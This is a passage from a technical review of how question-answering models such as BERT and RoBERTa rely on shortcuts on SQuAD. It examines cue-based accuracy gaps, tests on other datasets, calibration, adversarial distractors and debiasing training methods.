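| Length of the answer | 69.0 / 12.5 | 74.3 / 11.6 | 78.1 / 10.9 | 69.8 / 13.6 |
| Distance from answer to question word | 70.7 / 8.6 | 77.8 / 6.6 | 82.4 / 4.8 | 81.1 / 0.3 |
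| Similar vocabulary in question and answer | 75.4 / 2.6 | 80.7 / 2.3 | 84.4 / 2.4 | 79.9 / 0.6 |
| Number of names of the right type | 78.6 / 2.5 | 83.0 / 3.2 | 87.5 / 0.9 | 82.5 / 0.7 |
| Words shared by question and passage | 77.5 / 1.0 | 82.8 / 0.7 | 86.5 / 0.4 | 81.5 / 0.4 |
| Answer before or after the question's subject | 79.2 / 1.0 | 86.3 / 0.0 | 89.1 / 0.0 | 83.9 / 0.0 |
| Which sentence contains the answer | 82.2 / 0.0 | 86.9 / 0.0 | 89.4 / 0.0 | 84.0 / 0.0 |

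BERT's largest gap is for answer length, but the human column shows a slightly larger gap for people, probably because it is hard to agree on where a long answer starts and ends. BERT's gap therefore doesn't by itself show that it relies on answer length as a shortcut. Word distance is the only cue for which BERT-base's gap exceeds people's by more than about two points.

Answer position shows no gap, although Shinoda and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa tended to learn this shortcut when it worked on every training question. In ordinary SQuAD, many answers are outside the first sentence, which may be enough to keep a model from learning the shortcut. The real difference could still be as large as about five points, for the reason given above.

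### Harder questions and hidden shortcuts

The human comparison can't fully separate shortcut use from difficulty, because people and models don't find the same things hard. For example, an answer may be far from the question's words in the passage because the passage has switched from a person's name to "he". People follow the pronoun easily, but a model that is bad at pronouns would do worse on such questions even if it hadn't learned to prefer nearby answers. Its weak reading would then be counted as a shortcut.

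Two choices by Mikula and colleagues also make a shortcut easier to find. They take the smallest gap among the human annotators, which may understate how hard the second group is. They also search for the threshold that gives BERT-base the largest gap, then report that gap on the same questions they used for the search.

The measure can also miss shortcuts. A model might pick the nearest candidate whenever one is close and read carefully when none is. If its careful reading were just as accurate as the shortcut, the gap between the two groups' scores would be zero. The split measures how much accuracy a model loses on questions where the shortcut doesn't work, so it can't detect a shortcut that causes no such loss.

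This test is also limited to cues that somebody has thought of. Mikula and colleagues took five of their seven cues from earlier work and added two from their own experience with these models. If an unknown cue is equally common in both groups, it will raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged.

### Changing a single cue

A causal test would change one cue in a question, hold everything else fixed and see whether the model's answer changes. For word distance, a researcher could insert a clause that doesn't affect the correct answer between the question's words and the answer, moving them from four words apart to twelve. If BERT answered correctly before and wrongly after, either the distance or the clause itself must be responsible. Inserting a clause of the same length elsewhere in the passage would help separate the two effects. Because the test compares answers to the same question,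 differences in difficulty between questions wouldn't matter.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies this idea to text classifiers, including BERT and RoBERTa trained on MNLI. It distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's use of that correlation. In MNLI, for instance, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when it contains "never", but that doesn't show whether BERT uses the word in its predictions.

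In their method, a language model proposes surface patterns from unlabelled examples and writes each one as a small program. A statistical test then keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate samples of the data. The next check uses anti-shortcut examples, which contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these than on examples without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the causal test.

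For that test, GPT-4o makes the smallest edit it can that removes the pattern while preserving the right answer. The program checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The effect of the edit on example j is

Δpⱼ = p(y | x′ⱼ) − p(y | xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the original text, x′ⱼ the edited one, and p(y | …) the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the pattern. If the average is clearly below zero, Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as one the classifier exploits.

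BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested on MNLI, and RoBERTa relied on six. The patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data. For sentiment classification, none of the patterns passed the causal test. A cue can therefore be present in the training data without detectably affecting the model.

The edits don't always isolate a single cue. When a text contains several cues, GPT-4o's edit usually targets them all at once, so an effect attributed to one cue may come from another. The check on meaning also depends on a language model's judgement. A sentence-pair classifier is also simpler to test than an extractive model, whose answer may move to a different span for many reasons.

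### Using a shortcut and having only a shortcut

Even a clean causal result shows only that a cue has some effect on the model's output. If removing a word lowers the probability of a label from 0.95 to 0.90 on average, the effect will be statistically significant given enough examples, even if almost none of the model's answers change.

Mikula and colleagues' results suggest that BERT-base can do more than pick answers close to the question's words. If it couldn't, it should do badly when the nearest such word is more than seven words from the answer, but it gets 70.7% of those questions exactly right. RoBERTa-large gets 82.4%, slightly more than people, though its accuracy gap between nearby and distant answers is still larger than theirs. Both models seem to favour nearby answers but also have some other way to find distant ones, which could involve further shortcuts.

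A preference like this barely affects the total score. The harder group makes up 16% of the questions, and BERT scores roughly 14 points lower on it than on the other group, so removing that difference would add only about two points to its overall score. The preference can lower the score far more when someone adds a distractor that exploits it.

A high score is no evidence of ability only if a shortcut could produce that score by itself. HotpotQA nearly meets this condition. A BERT model that read each paragraph separately nearly matched the best system of the time, so that system's score gave little reason to think it could combine paragraphs. On SQuAD 1.1, BERT kept two thirds of its F1 with coded text. Matching patterns of repeated words can therefore explain a large part of its normal score, but the rest requires some use of what the words mean.

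A model can also use cues without depending on them. BERT kept almost all of its COPA score after training on questions where the cues no longer helped.

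## Do other test sets expose what the held-out set hides?

Researchers can test a model on questions from a different source, called an out-of-distribution test, without first listing the cues they suspect it uses. If the model has learned to rely on the writing habits of SQuAD's crowdworkers, its score should fall on questions that other people wrote about other texts. These questions are also ordinary English, so scrambled input can't explain a failure.

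Testing on another dataset exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops working there. For example, a model that tends to pick answers near the question's words will keep its score on any dataset where the answers are usually near those words. A low score is also ambiguous, because the new questions may be harder in general or may follow different conventions about where an answer ends.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) reports typical scores for BERT-base fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1. The model's exact match was 81.0 on SQuAD 1.1, but 48.4 on TriviaQA, 44.9 on HotpotQA, 42.8 on Natural Questions, 40.5 on NewsQA and 18.0 on SearchQA, which pairs clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with web page snippets.

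When Kamath and colleagues added 2,000 SearchQA examples to the SQuAD training data, the SearchQA score rose from 18.0 to 59.8. A model already trained on all of SQuAD is unlikely to have become much better at reading from so few examples. It more probably learned what SearchQA's passages and answers look like, or learned cues specific to SearchQA. The same treatment raised the NewsQA score by only 3.5 points.

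### The same procedure with new text

Existing datasets differ from SQuAD in several ways at once, including the passages, the instructions and the people who wrote the questions. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, changed only the passages. They repeated the SQuAD procedure with the original task instructions and interface, the same time per task and the same pay adjusted for inflation. Their passages came from fresh Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and matched SQuAD's in length.

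The fresh Wikipedia set tests for a problem that is easy to confuse with shortcuts. Researchers had spent years adjusting models to do better on the same test questions, so the scores might have come to reflect those particular questions. Let S be the old test set, from source D, and S′ a new one, from source D′. If L is a model's average error, then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

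The first bracket is the effect of reusing the test set, the second is the effect of changing the source, and the third is the sampling error in the new set. With fresh Wikipedia articles, D and D′ are nearly the same, so a large difference in scores between the two test sets would point to overfitting.

Miller and colleagues ran over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new sets. A team of graduate students and postdocs answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 training questions and checking their answers. The table shows how many F1 points each group lost compared with the original SQuAD questions.

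| | New Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, average | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| BERT-large | 1.9 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| People | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

There is little sign that the models overfit the old SQuAD test set. On the new Wikipedia questions, the best models' scores dropped slightly more than the weakest models' did, but human scores dropped as much as the best models', and overfitting can't explain the human drop. High SQuAD scores therefore carry over to new questions of the same kind, but so would any shortcuts the models had learned.

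People in this experiment scored 95.1 on SQuAD's development questions, compared with 91.2 in the original human baseline. BERT-large scored 92.7 on the test set, so better-prepared people outscore it even on the original benchmark.

Models' scores fall more than people's on Reddit and Amazon. The fresh Wikipedia set is the better baseline for measuring this, because the same crowdworking procedure produced all four new sets. Between the Wikipedia and Amazon sets, people lose 0.3 points and BERT-large loses 10.0. A variant of XLNet nearly matched people on SQuAD, with 94.9, but scored 85.7 on Amazon, where people scored 92.1.

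Miller and colleagues tested whether the make-up of the questions explained the drop in scores. They split SQuAD by answer type, measured each model's score on each type, and reweighted those scores to match the mix of types in the new sets. For Reddit, this predicted a loss of two or three points, far less than the 14.0 observed. Differences in sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and differences in the kind of reasoning predicted almost no loss. Removing faulty questions from the Amazon set changed the average score by less than 0.1.

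Shortcuts are only one possible cause of the loss on Amazon reviews. Crowdworkers had the same instructions and a paragraph in front of them, so they presumably reused its words as often for a review as for an encyclopedia article, and word matching should still work on Amazon. The models may instead handle informal writing badly. The small loss on the *New York Times* doesn't show that the models are free of shortcuts either, because the cues that question writers create are probably also present in questions about newspaper articles.

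### Scores that rise together

Models with higher SQuAD scores also did better on the new sets, and the relationship was nearly linear. Each extra point on SQuAD was associated with about 1.0 extra points on the *New York Times* set, 1.2 on Reddit and 1.4 on Amazon.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern on a larger scale, testing over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Nearly all did worse on the other datasets, but among fully fine-tuned models the SQuAD score largely determined how much worse. The relationship between SQuAD scores and scores on the other datasets is roughly linear after each score s, written as a proportion, is converted to log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%.

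Because of this trend, a higher score on another dataset may only mean that the model is better at SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is how far a model lies above the trend:

ρ(f) = s_out(f) − β(s_in(f))

Here s_in is the F1 of model f on SQuAD, s_out is its average F1 on the other datasets, and β gives the s_out expected of a fully fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score.

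By this measure, architecture and number of parameters made little difference to how robust fine-tuned models were. Two training methods meant to improve robustness had no noticeable effect. Six fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa-large with different random starts were also about equally robust, though most other fine-tuned models had only one run.

The exceptions were models that had seen little or no SQuAD data. The best model given only a few examples in its input, with no fine-tuning, scored more than ten points below the best fine-tuned model on SQuAD but about the same on the other datasets. Some GPT models that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned on a small number of SQuAD examples also lay above the trend, and they moved closer to it as the number of examples grew from 16 to 1,024. Part of what models learn from fine-tuning on SQuAD is therefore useful mainly on SQuAD. That could include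 both shortcuts and harmless conventions, such as how long an answer should be.

Fine-tuned models that follow a common trend could still all rely on the same shortcuts. Miller and colleagues' results under AddSent suggest that the models also differ in ways that changing the source of the text doesn't reveal. A straight line fitted to the SQuAD scores accounts for 89% to 99% of the variation in F1 on the four new sets, but only 73% under AddSent. A model's held-out score is therefore a better predictor of its performance on reviews or newspaper articles than of its resistance to distractor sentences.

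### Ranking models by their shortcuts

Checking whether out-of-distribution tests detect shortcuts requires measuring the shortcuts separately and comparing the results. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues did this for ten models trained on SQuAD. Five were among the thirty most-downloaded question-answering models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and these five together had over 2.4 million downloads a month. The team trained the other five, including BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, under matching conditions.

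They ranked the ten models by exact match on each of five other datasets: TriviaQA, NewsQA, SearchQA, Natural Questions and AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a trained model. They also ranked the models by reliance on five of the seven cues Mikula and colleagues tested: word distance, answer length, similar vocabulary in question and answer, shared words, and names of the right type. For each cue, they split SQuAD's validation questions in the same way and measured the percentage by which a model's score fell on questions where the cue doesn't work. They then averaged each model's position across the five cues to get the overall shortcut ranking.

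They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models. If two rankings of n models put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

apart from a small correction for ties. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Ten models make 45 pairs. By the published scores, Natural Questions puts 24 pairs in the same order as the shortcut ranking and 20 in the opposite order, and one pair is tied. That makes τ 4/45, or 0.09.

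In a further experiment, whose results are in the last column below, the team trained RoBERTa-large separately on each dataset and measured the model's average reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts.

| Dataset | τ with the shortcut ranking | Average drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (validation) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
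| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

The values shown here come from the paper's figure. Its table gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, but the published scores reproduce the figure's values.

Ranking models by their scores on Natural Questions or SearchQA reveals less about their shortcuts than ranking them by their scores on SQuAD's own held-out questions. For two unrelated rankings of ten models, τ would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so neither dataset does clearly better than a random order. The other three datasets do, but they are only slightly better than SQuAD. Ranking by TriviaQA puts four pairs of models in the wrong order and ranking by SQuAD puts six, a difference too small to recommend one over the other.

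The comparison also favours SQuAD because the shortcut measurements use the same validation questions as the SQuAD score. A model that improves on the questions where a shortcut fails will both raise its SQuAD score and lower its measured reliance on the shortcut, so the two rankings will partly agree for that reason alone.

A test set can identify the best model without ranking all ten well. ELECTRA-large, another pre-trained encoder, relied least on the shortcuts. It scores highest on SearchQA, which ranks the other models badly, but 0.08 points below DeBERTa-large on TriviaQA. T5-large, which writes its answers instead of marking a span, scores highest on both Natural Questions and NewsQA.

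T5-large's average drop is 4.65%, which is 29% more than ELECTRA-large's 3.61%, though the paper's text gives 23%. Most of the difference comes from answer length. On word distance, T5-large has the smallest drop of all ten models. Since people also do much worse on SQuAD questions with long answers, T5-large may be a less risky choice than its shortcut ranking suggests.

### Shortcuts that datasets share

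RoBERTa-large relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA as after training on SQuAD itself. (Elsewhere, the paper reports an average drop of 3.9% for the SQuAD-trained model, which would make the ratio about four.) Training on AdversarialQA or NewsQA led to slightly lower average reliance than training on SQuAD, but the model still relied significantly on several shortcuts.

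The factor of five probably overstates the difference in shortcut use, because all the measurements use SQuAD questions, which are unfamiliar to a model trained on trivia. If its training answers were short names, for example, the model will do badly on SQuAD's longer answers whatever rule it follows. But answer length can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment, Mikula and colleagues found that training RoBERTa-large on TriviaQA magnified all the gaps they had identified on SQuAD.

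If datasets share a shortcut, learning it can raise the score on the out-of-distribution test. Mikula and colleagues saw something like this when they tried to make BERT-base rely less on word distance, using a method that lowers the model's confidence on training examples the shortcut can solve. The model's F1 rose by 2.8 points on average over three other datasets, and by 7.5 on Natural Questions. Those scores alone would have made the method look successful, but the model's accuracy gap for word distance grew by 1.1 points.

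A dataset that trains a model badly can still be a good test, as TriviaQA shows. Štefánik and colleagues considered dataset size, passage length and passage format as explanations, and only format seemed to affect how well a dataset works as a test. SearchQA's passages contain markers between snippets, and Natural Questions' passages contain in-text references. The researchers suspect that scores on these datasets mostly measure how well a model handles such formatting.

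Kamath and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 extra training examples fits this suspicion. The examples raised BERT's score by 42 points on SearchQA and 12 on Natural Questions, but by only 2 on TriviaQA and 4 on NewsQA. The datasets where the examples helped most also have the rankings that agree least with the shortcut ranking. With only four datasets, that could be a coincidence.

A test on data from another source is therefore more informative when paired with a test for the suspected cue. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) recommends this combination for fake news and sarcasm detection, where a model may be able to guess the answer from text length. It asks for a held-out score, a score on at least one other dataset without further training, and a check that accuracy doesn't depend heavily on length.

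### Does the model's confidence give a warning?

A model that relied on shortcuts would do less harm if its confidence dropped whenever the shortcut was likely to fail. Researchers usually assess confidence by calibration, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. They sort the n predictions into bins Bₘ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

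ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is their average confidence. If a cue is right 97% of the time and a model following it gives every answer a probability of 0.97, the error is zero. The model is perfectly calibrated for as long as the cue holds, so good calibration on held-out questions is no evidence against a shortcut.

Bihani and Rayz (2024) report in *The Reliability Paradox* that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text-classification datasets. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the three words that influenced it most were all among the words most strongly associated with the predicted label.

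Their figures support the claim unevenly. BERT made the most shortcut predictions both when judging whether sentences were grammatical and when sorting questions by type, but its calibration error was the lowest on the first task (0.11) and by far the highest on the second (0.39). Their definition of a shortcut is also broad enough that it can include "awesome" in a positive review. None of the models had to answer a question, so the result may not carry over to SQuAD.

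Kamath and colleagues tested a question-answering model's confidence, though they didn't measure its use of shortcuts. When their SQuAD-trained BERT gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets. Its average confidence was lower on the other datasets, but still higher than its accuracy.

This limits how many questions such a model can safely answer. On an equal mixture of SQuAD and another dataset, BERT could answer 48% of the questions while keeping 80% of its answers correct. If its errors could be predicted perfectly, it could have answered 75%. Kamath and colleagues reached 56% by training a small separate model to predict BERT's errors from its five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (2021) reports gains from also giving such a model information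 about the content of the question and passage.

Some of the error predictor's remaining mistakes were arguably sensible. In one test on HotpotQA, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 correct answers that it had flagged as likely errors. In 65 of them, the answer was the only span in the passage that could plausibly fit the question, so BERT had probably found it by elimination.

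## Can better data or training remove the reliance?

A developer who knows that a model matches words can add training examples on which matching fails, change the training loss or collect different questions. Any of these remedies can seem to work without removing the reliance. The model may learn only to pass the test that exposed the shortcut, or the gap between easy and hard questions may close because the model has become worse at the easy ones. A fair test of a remedy therefore needs both the ordinary held-out score and a score on questions that the remedy wasn't designed for.

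### Training on distractor sentences

The most direct remedy is to add the perturbation to the training data, which Jia and Liang tried with BiDAF. Paying crowdworkers to correct a distractor for every SQuAD training question would have cost too much, so they ran only the automatic steps of AddSent, which produce rough and sometimes ungrammatical sentences. They trained one BiDAF model on the original examples and another on both the original and altered examples, then scored both models by F1.

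| Test questions | Trained on originals | Trained on originals and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent, modified | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The modified test puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. It also replaces AddSent's fake answers with new ones, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". On AddSent, the extra training recovered 35.6 of the 41.0 points that BiDAF had lost, but on the modified test it recovered only 4.9 of 41.5.

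Jia and Liang conclude that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Their modified test changes both the position of the added sentence and the fake answers, so it can't separate the two behaviors. Either one is a new shortcut, and neither could be detected from the score on original questions, which fell by only 0.7 points.

*Combating Short Circuit Behavior in Natural Language Reasoning* (Huang, Ren and Zhu) alters the options in multiple-choice questions in two ways. "Crossover" replaces a question's wrong option with the right option from another question. Each option is then the right answer to some question, so a word that is common in right answers no longer helps, and the model has to compare the options with the premise. "Mutation" swaps two neighbouring words in an option to make the model more sensitive to word order.

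The researchers added about as many altered questions to the training data as there were originals, then tested the models on ten kinds of alteration, including negation, changed names and synonyms. The table shows RoBERTa-base's accuracy with and without this extra training. The task in ROC is to choose the right ending to a four-sentence story.

| | Ordinary test, without | Ordinary test, with | Altered test, without | Altered test, with |
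|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | 92.7 | 91.9 | 82.3 | 93.1 |
| COPA | 76.4 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 87.3 |
| ARCT | 78.8 | 75.0 | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| ReClor | 51.0 | 48.4 | 36.8 | 55.8 |

The overall gains on the altered tests don't show whether RoBERTa improved on alterations it hadn't trained on. It had trained on crossover and mutation, two of the ten alterations, which supply about a third of the test questions. On COPA, a rise of 35 points on those questions alone would produce the whole gain.

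Huang and colleagues write that their methods don't harm ordinary performance, but RoBERTa lost between 0.8 and 3.8 points on all four ordinary tests. BERT gained 10.4 points on COPA, but it also gained 6.6 when the extra questions were just translated into another language and back, so much of the improvement probably came from having more than COPA's 500 training questions.

### A weak model that takes over the shortcut

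Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, leave the training examples as they are and change what the model learns from them. They first train a weak model that can use only the shortcut. For SQuAD, this model scores each sentence by its TF-IDF similarity to the question and gives every token in the sentence that same score, so it can pick out a likely sentence but can't find the answer within it.

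They then combine this weak model with the main model during training. Let p be the main model's probabilities for the possible answers and b the weak model's. The simplest combination, the bias product, is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

This multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The loss depends on p̂, but training adjusts only the main model, which later answers the test questions on its own.

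For example, suppose a passage contains two possible answers and the main model is undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for each. On a question where the shortcut works, the weak model gives the right answer 0.9. The combined probability is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The gradient that pushes up the main model's score for the right answer has size 1 − p̂, which is 0.1 here. On an anti-shortcut example, the weak model assigns the right answer a probability of only 0.1, so p̂ is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.9, nine times as large. Without the weak model, both gradients would be 0.5.

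The bias product assumes that, once the right answer is known, the cue is independent of everything else in the example. To test what happens when this is false, Clark and colleagues added a token to MNLI examples that usually gave away the label, and a second token that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model gave the label it indicated an average probability of only 22.5%, instead of the correct one third. The main model had learned to cancel out the weak model's expected mistakes, and it continued to do so when used without the weak model.

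A second version, LearnedMixin, lets the main model decide how much weight the weak one gets:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

Here g(x) is a non-negative number that the main model computes for each input x. Training can set g(x) close to zero, which defeats the purpose because the main model is then free to learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows as the weak model's contribution becomes more uniform across the answers.

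They also tried reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability the weak model assigns to the right answer. The table shows F1 scores for an improved version of BiDAF.

| Training method | AddSent | AddOneSent | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 41.6 | 53.1 | 80.6 |
| Bias product | 47.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 |
| LearnedMixin | 42.3 | 53.5 | 80.4 |
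| LearnedMixin with penalty | 51.8 | 60.7 | 75.9 |

Reweighting probably fails here because the weak model spreads its probability over whole sentences. It never assigns a high probability to the right answer, so all the examples keep nearly the same weight.

LearnedMixin with the penalty gains 6.8 points under AddOneSent and loses 4.7 on ordinary questions, so it improves the overall score only if more than about 40% of the questions contain a distractor. Clark and colleagues suggest that such losses occur because the main model learns little from questions the weak one already answers, which in effect shrinks the training set.

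Even these gains are somewhat overstated. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the strength of the penalty using the test set. They also had their weak model ignore pronouns and numbers because AddSent's distractors never repeat those from the question. With a weak model that used all the words, the gain under AddSent fell from 9.3 points to 5.8, and the loss on ordinary questions rose to 6.5. BERT-base does about as well under AddSent without any such treatment, and better than BiDAF on ordinary questions.

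The trade-off was better for BERT-base on MNLI, where the weak model used word overlap between the sentences. Reweighting raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2% but lowered it on MNLI by 0.7 points. The bias product and LearnedMixin with the penalty raised HANS accuracy less, though Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs.

### Does weakening one shortcut strengthen another?

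Mikula and colleagues compared three methods on SQuAD with BERT-base, using the gap measure described earlier. Resampling repeats questions from the smaller group, such as those with answers far from the question's words, until both groups are the same size. LearnedMixin works as described above, but its weak model is a BERT-sized network trained from scratch on questions where the shortcut works. Confidence regularisation trains the main model to copy the probabilities of a normally trained BERT, after making those probabilities less confident on examples that are easy for the weak model.

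They trained a separate model for each combination of method and cue, with six cues in total. The table averages over the cues, and each model's gap is for the cue it was trained to resist. The last column gives the average change in F1 on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| | Gap | Exact match on harder group | Change on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 4.7 | 75.1 | |
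| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 76.1 | +2.3 |
| People | 2.6 | 79.8 | |

Resampling and LearnedMixin narrowed the gap, but on average they lowered accuracy on the harder questions too, so most of the narrowing must have come from larger losses on the easier ones. For answer length, LearnedMixin cut the gap from 12.5 points to 0.9, but accuracy on questions with long answers rose by only 1.4 points. The rest of the change came from a loss of roughly ten points on questions with short answers, which people also find easier.

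Word distance is the best test of these methods because it is the only cue for which BERT's gap was much larger than people's. The gap was 8.6 points after normal training, 6.7 with resampling, 9.3 with LearnedMixin and 9.7 with confidence regularisation. None of the methods raised accuracy on distant answers by more than a point. Mikula and colleagues had tuned the last two methods using models aimed at word distance, but for high scores rather than a small gap. Resampling may have failed because equal groups still contain too few anti-shortcut examples. Shinoda and colleagues needed a share of at least 70% to get equal scores.

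Training against one cue often increased the reliance on another. Of the 15 models trained against a cue other than word distance, 13 had a larger word-distance gap than normally trained BERT. The largest increase, 3.8 points, came from using LearnedMixin against the cue based on names of the right type. Using LearnedMixin against the answer's position relative to the question's subject widened the answer-length gap by 4.9 points. On average, LearnedMixin widened the gaps for cues it didn't target by 0.6 points, more than the other two methods.

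These comparisons all use the same single run of normally trained BERT. If that run happened to have a small word-distance gap, most of the other models would seem to have got worse. Chance could easily explain the increases of less than a point, but it is less likely to explain LearnedMixin's increases of two to four points.

The methods that narrowed the gaps didn't improve performance on other datasets. LearnedMixin had the smallest average gap but lost as much as 21.4 points on Natural Questions. Confidence regularisation left the average gap almost unchanged but improved performance on other datasets, perhaps because those datasets share shortcuts with SQuAD.

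### Counterfactual pairs and filtering

Another approach is to change the dataset so that the cue stops predicting the answer. A counterfactual pair consists of an example and a copy edited just enough to change the right answer. Any cue in the unedited part then occurs equally often with both answers. Balanced COPA works this way, and training on it closed most of BERT's accuracy gap between easy and hard questions with little loss in overall accuracy.

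*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which crowdworkers edited documents to fit a different label. Models trained on the edited documents generalised better to data from other sources. But such edits can leave or create other cues, such as the matching negations in the balanced version of ARCT.

Filtering removes examples that are too predictable, and nobody has to name the cue beforehand. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, describe a filtering algorithm called AFLite:

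1. A model fine-tuned on a separate part of the data turns each example into a vector.
2. The program repeatedly splits the examples at random, trains a simple classifier on the vectors in one part and predicts the labels in the other.
3. It calculates each example's predictability, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. It removes the most predictable examples above a threshold, then repeats the process until a round removes only a few.

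According to Phang and colleagues, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) filtered out predictable examples and found that models trained on the rest generalised better to other datasets. But a model can also predict an answer correctly without relying on a shortcut, so filtering may remove good training examples too.

Phang and colleagues filtered only test sets, using 18 different models to produce the vectors. On MNLI, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with a version of DeBERTa-large, none scored above 45%. Human annotators had disagreed on unusually many of the remaining examples. If the same happens in a filtered training set, a model will learn more from debatable labels.

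### Questions written to defeat a model

Filtering can only select from existing questions. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write new questions that a SQuAD-trained model would get wrong. A worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and then the model answered the question. If the two answers had an F1 above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker tried again. The interface included advice not to reuse words from the passage.

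AdversarialQA consists of three sets of 12,000 questions, which workers wrote to beat BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large respectively. Workers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions and RoBERTa with 44.0%. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged three words in SQuAD, but two in the questions written against RoBERTa.

The table shows F1 for RoBERTa after training on 10,000 questions of each kind. The scores on SQuAD are lower than usual because Bartolo and colleagues accepted only one reference answer per question.

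| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |
| People, without training | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 | |

Training on adversarial questions raises scores on all three adversarial test sets, but it lowers the SQuAD score, especially when the questions were written against a strong model. Combining the adversarial questions with SQuAD's training data avoids this drop. RoBERTa scored 86.9 on SQuAD after training on all of SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, compared with 86.3 after training on SQuAD alone. Its score on the questions written against RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 52.7, which is still 21 points below the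 human score.

A common objection, which is partly true, is that such questions target the peculiarities of one model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each opponent on the same data with a different random start. The original BERT had an exact match of zero on the questions written against it, by design, but the retrained versions averaged 18.9, so part of the difficulty came from a single training run. Phang and colleagues found that filtering a test set with one model particularly hurts models built on the same pre-trained encoder, and that the ranking of models depends on which model does the filtering. They saw signs of a similar disadvantage for the opponent on AdversarialQA.

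The objection is weaker for training data than for test data. After training on questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model without BERT-style pre-training, RoBERTa scored 39.9 on questions written to fool RoBERTa. Training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself raised the score by only 1.1 points. Bartolo and colleagues suggest having question writers try to fool several models, so that the data depends less on any one of them. Phang and colleagues cite work by Wallace and colleagues (2021) in which models did better after training on adversarial data collected over many rounds.

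### Do the gains carry over?

Bartolo and colleagues compared their questions with SQuAD's, which different people had written years earlier. Kaushik and colleagues avoided these differences by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions against BERT-large, against ELECTRA-large or without any model. All the groups wrote about the same passages for the same base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

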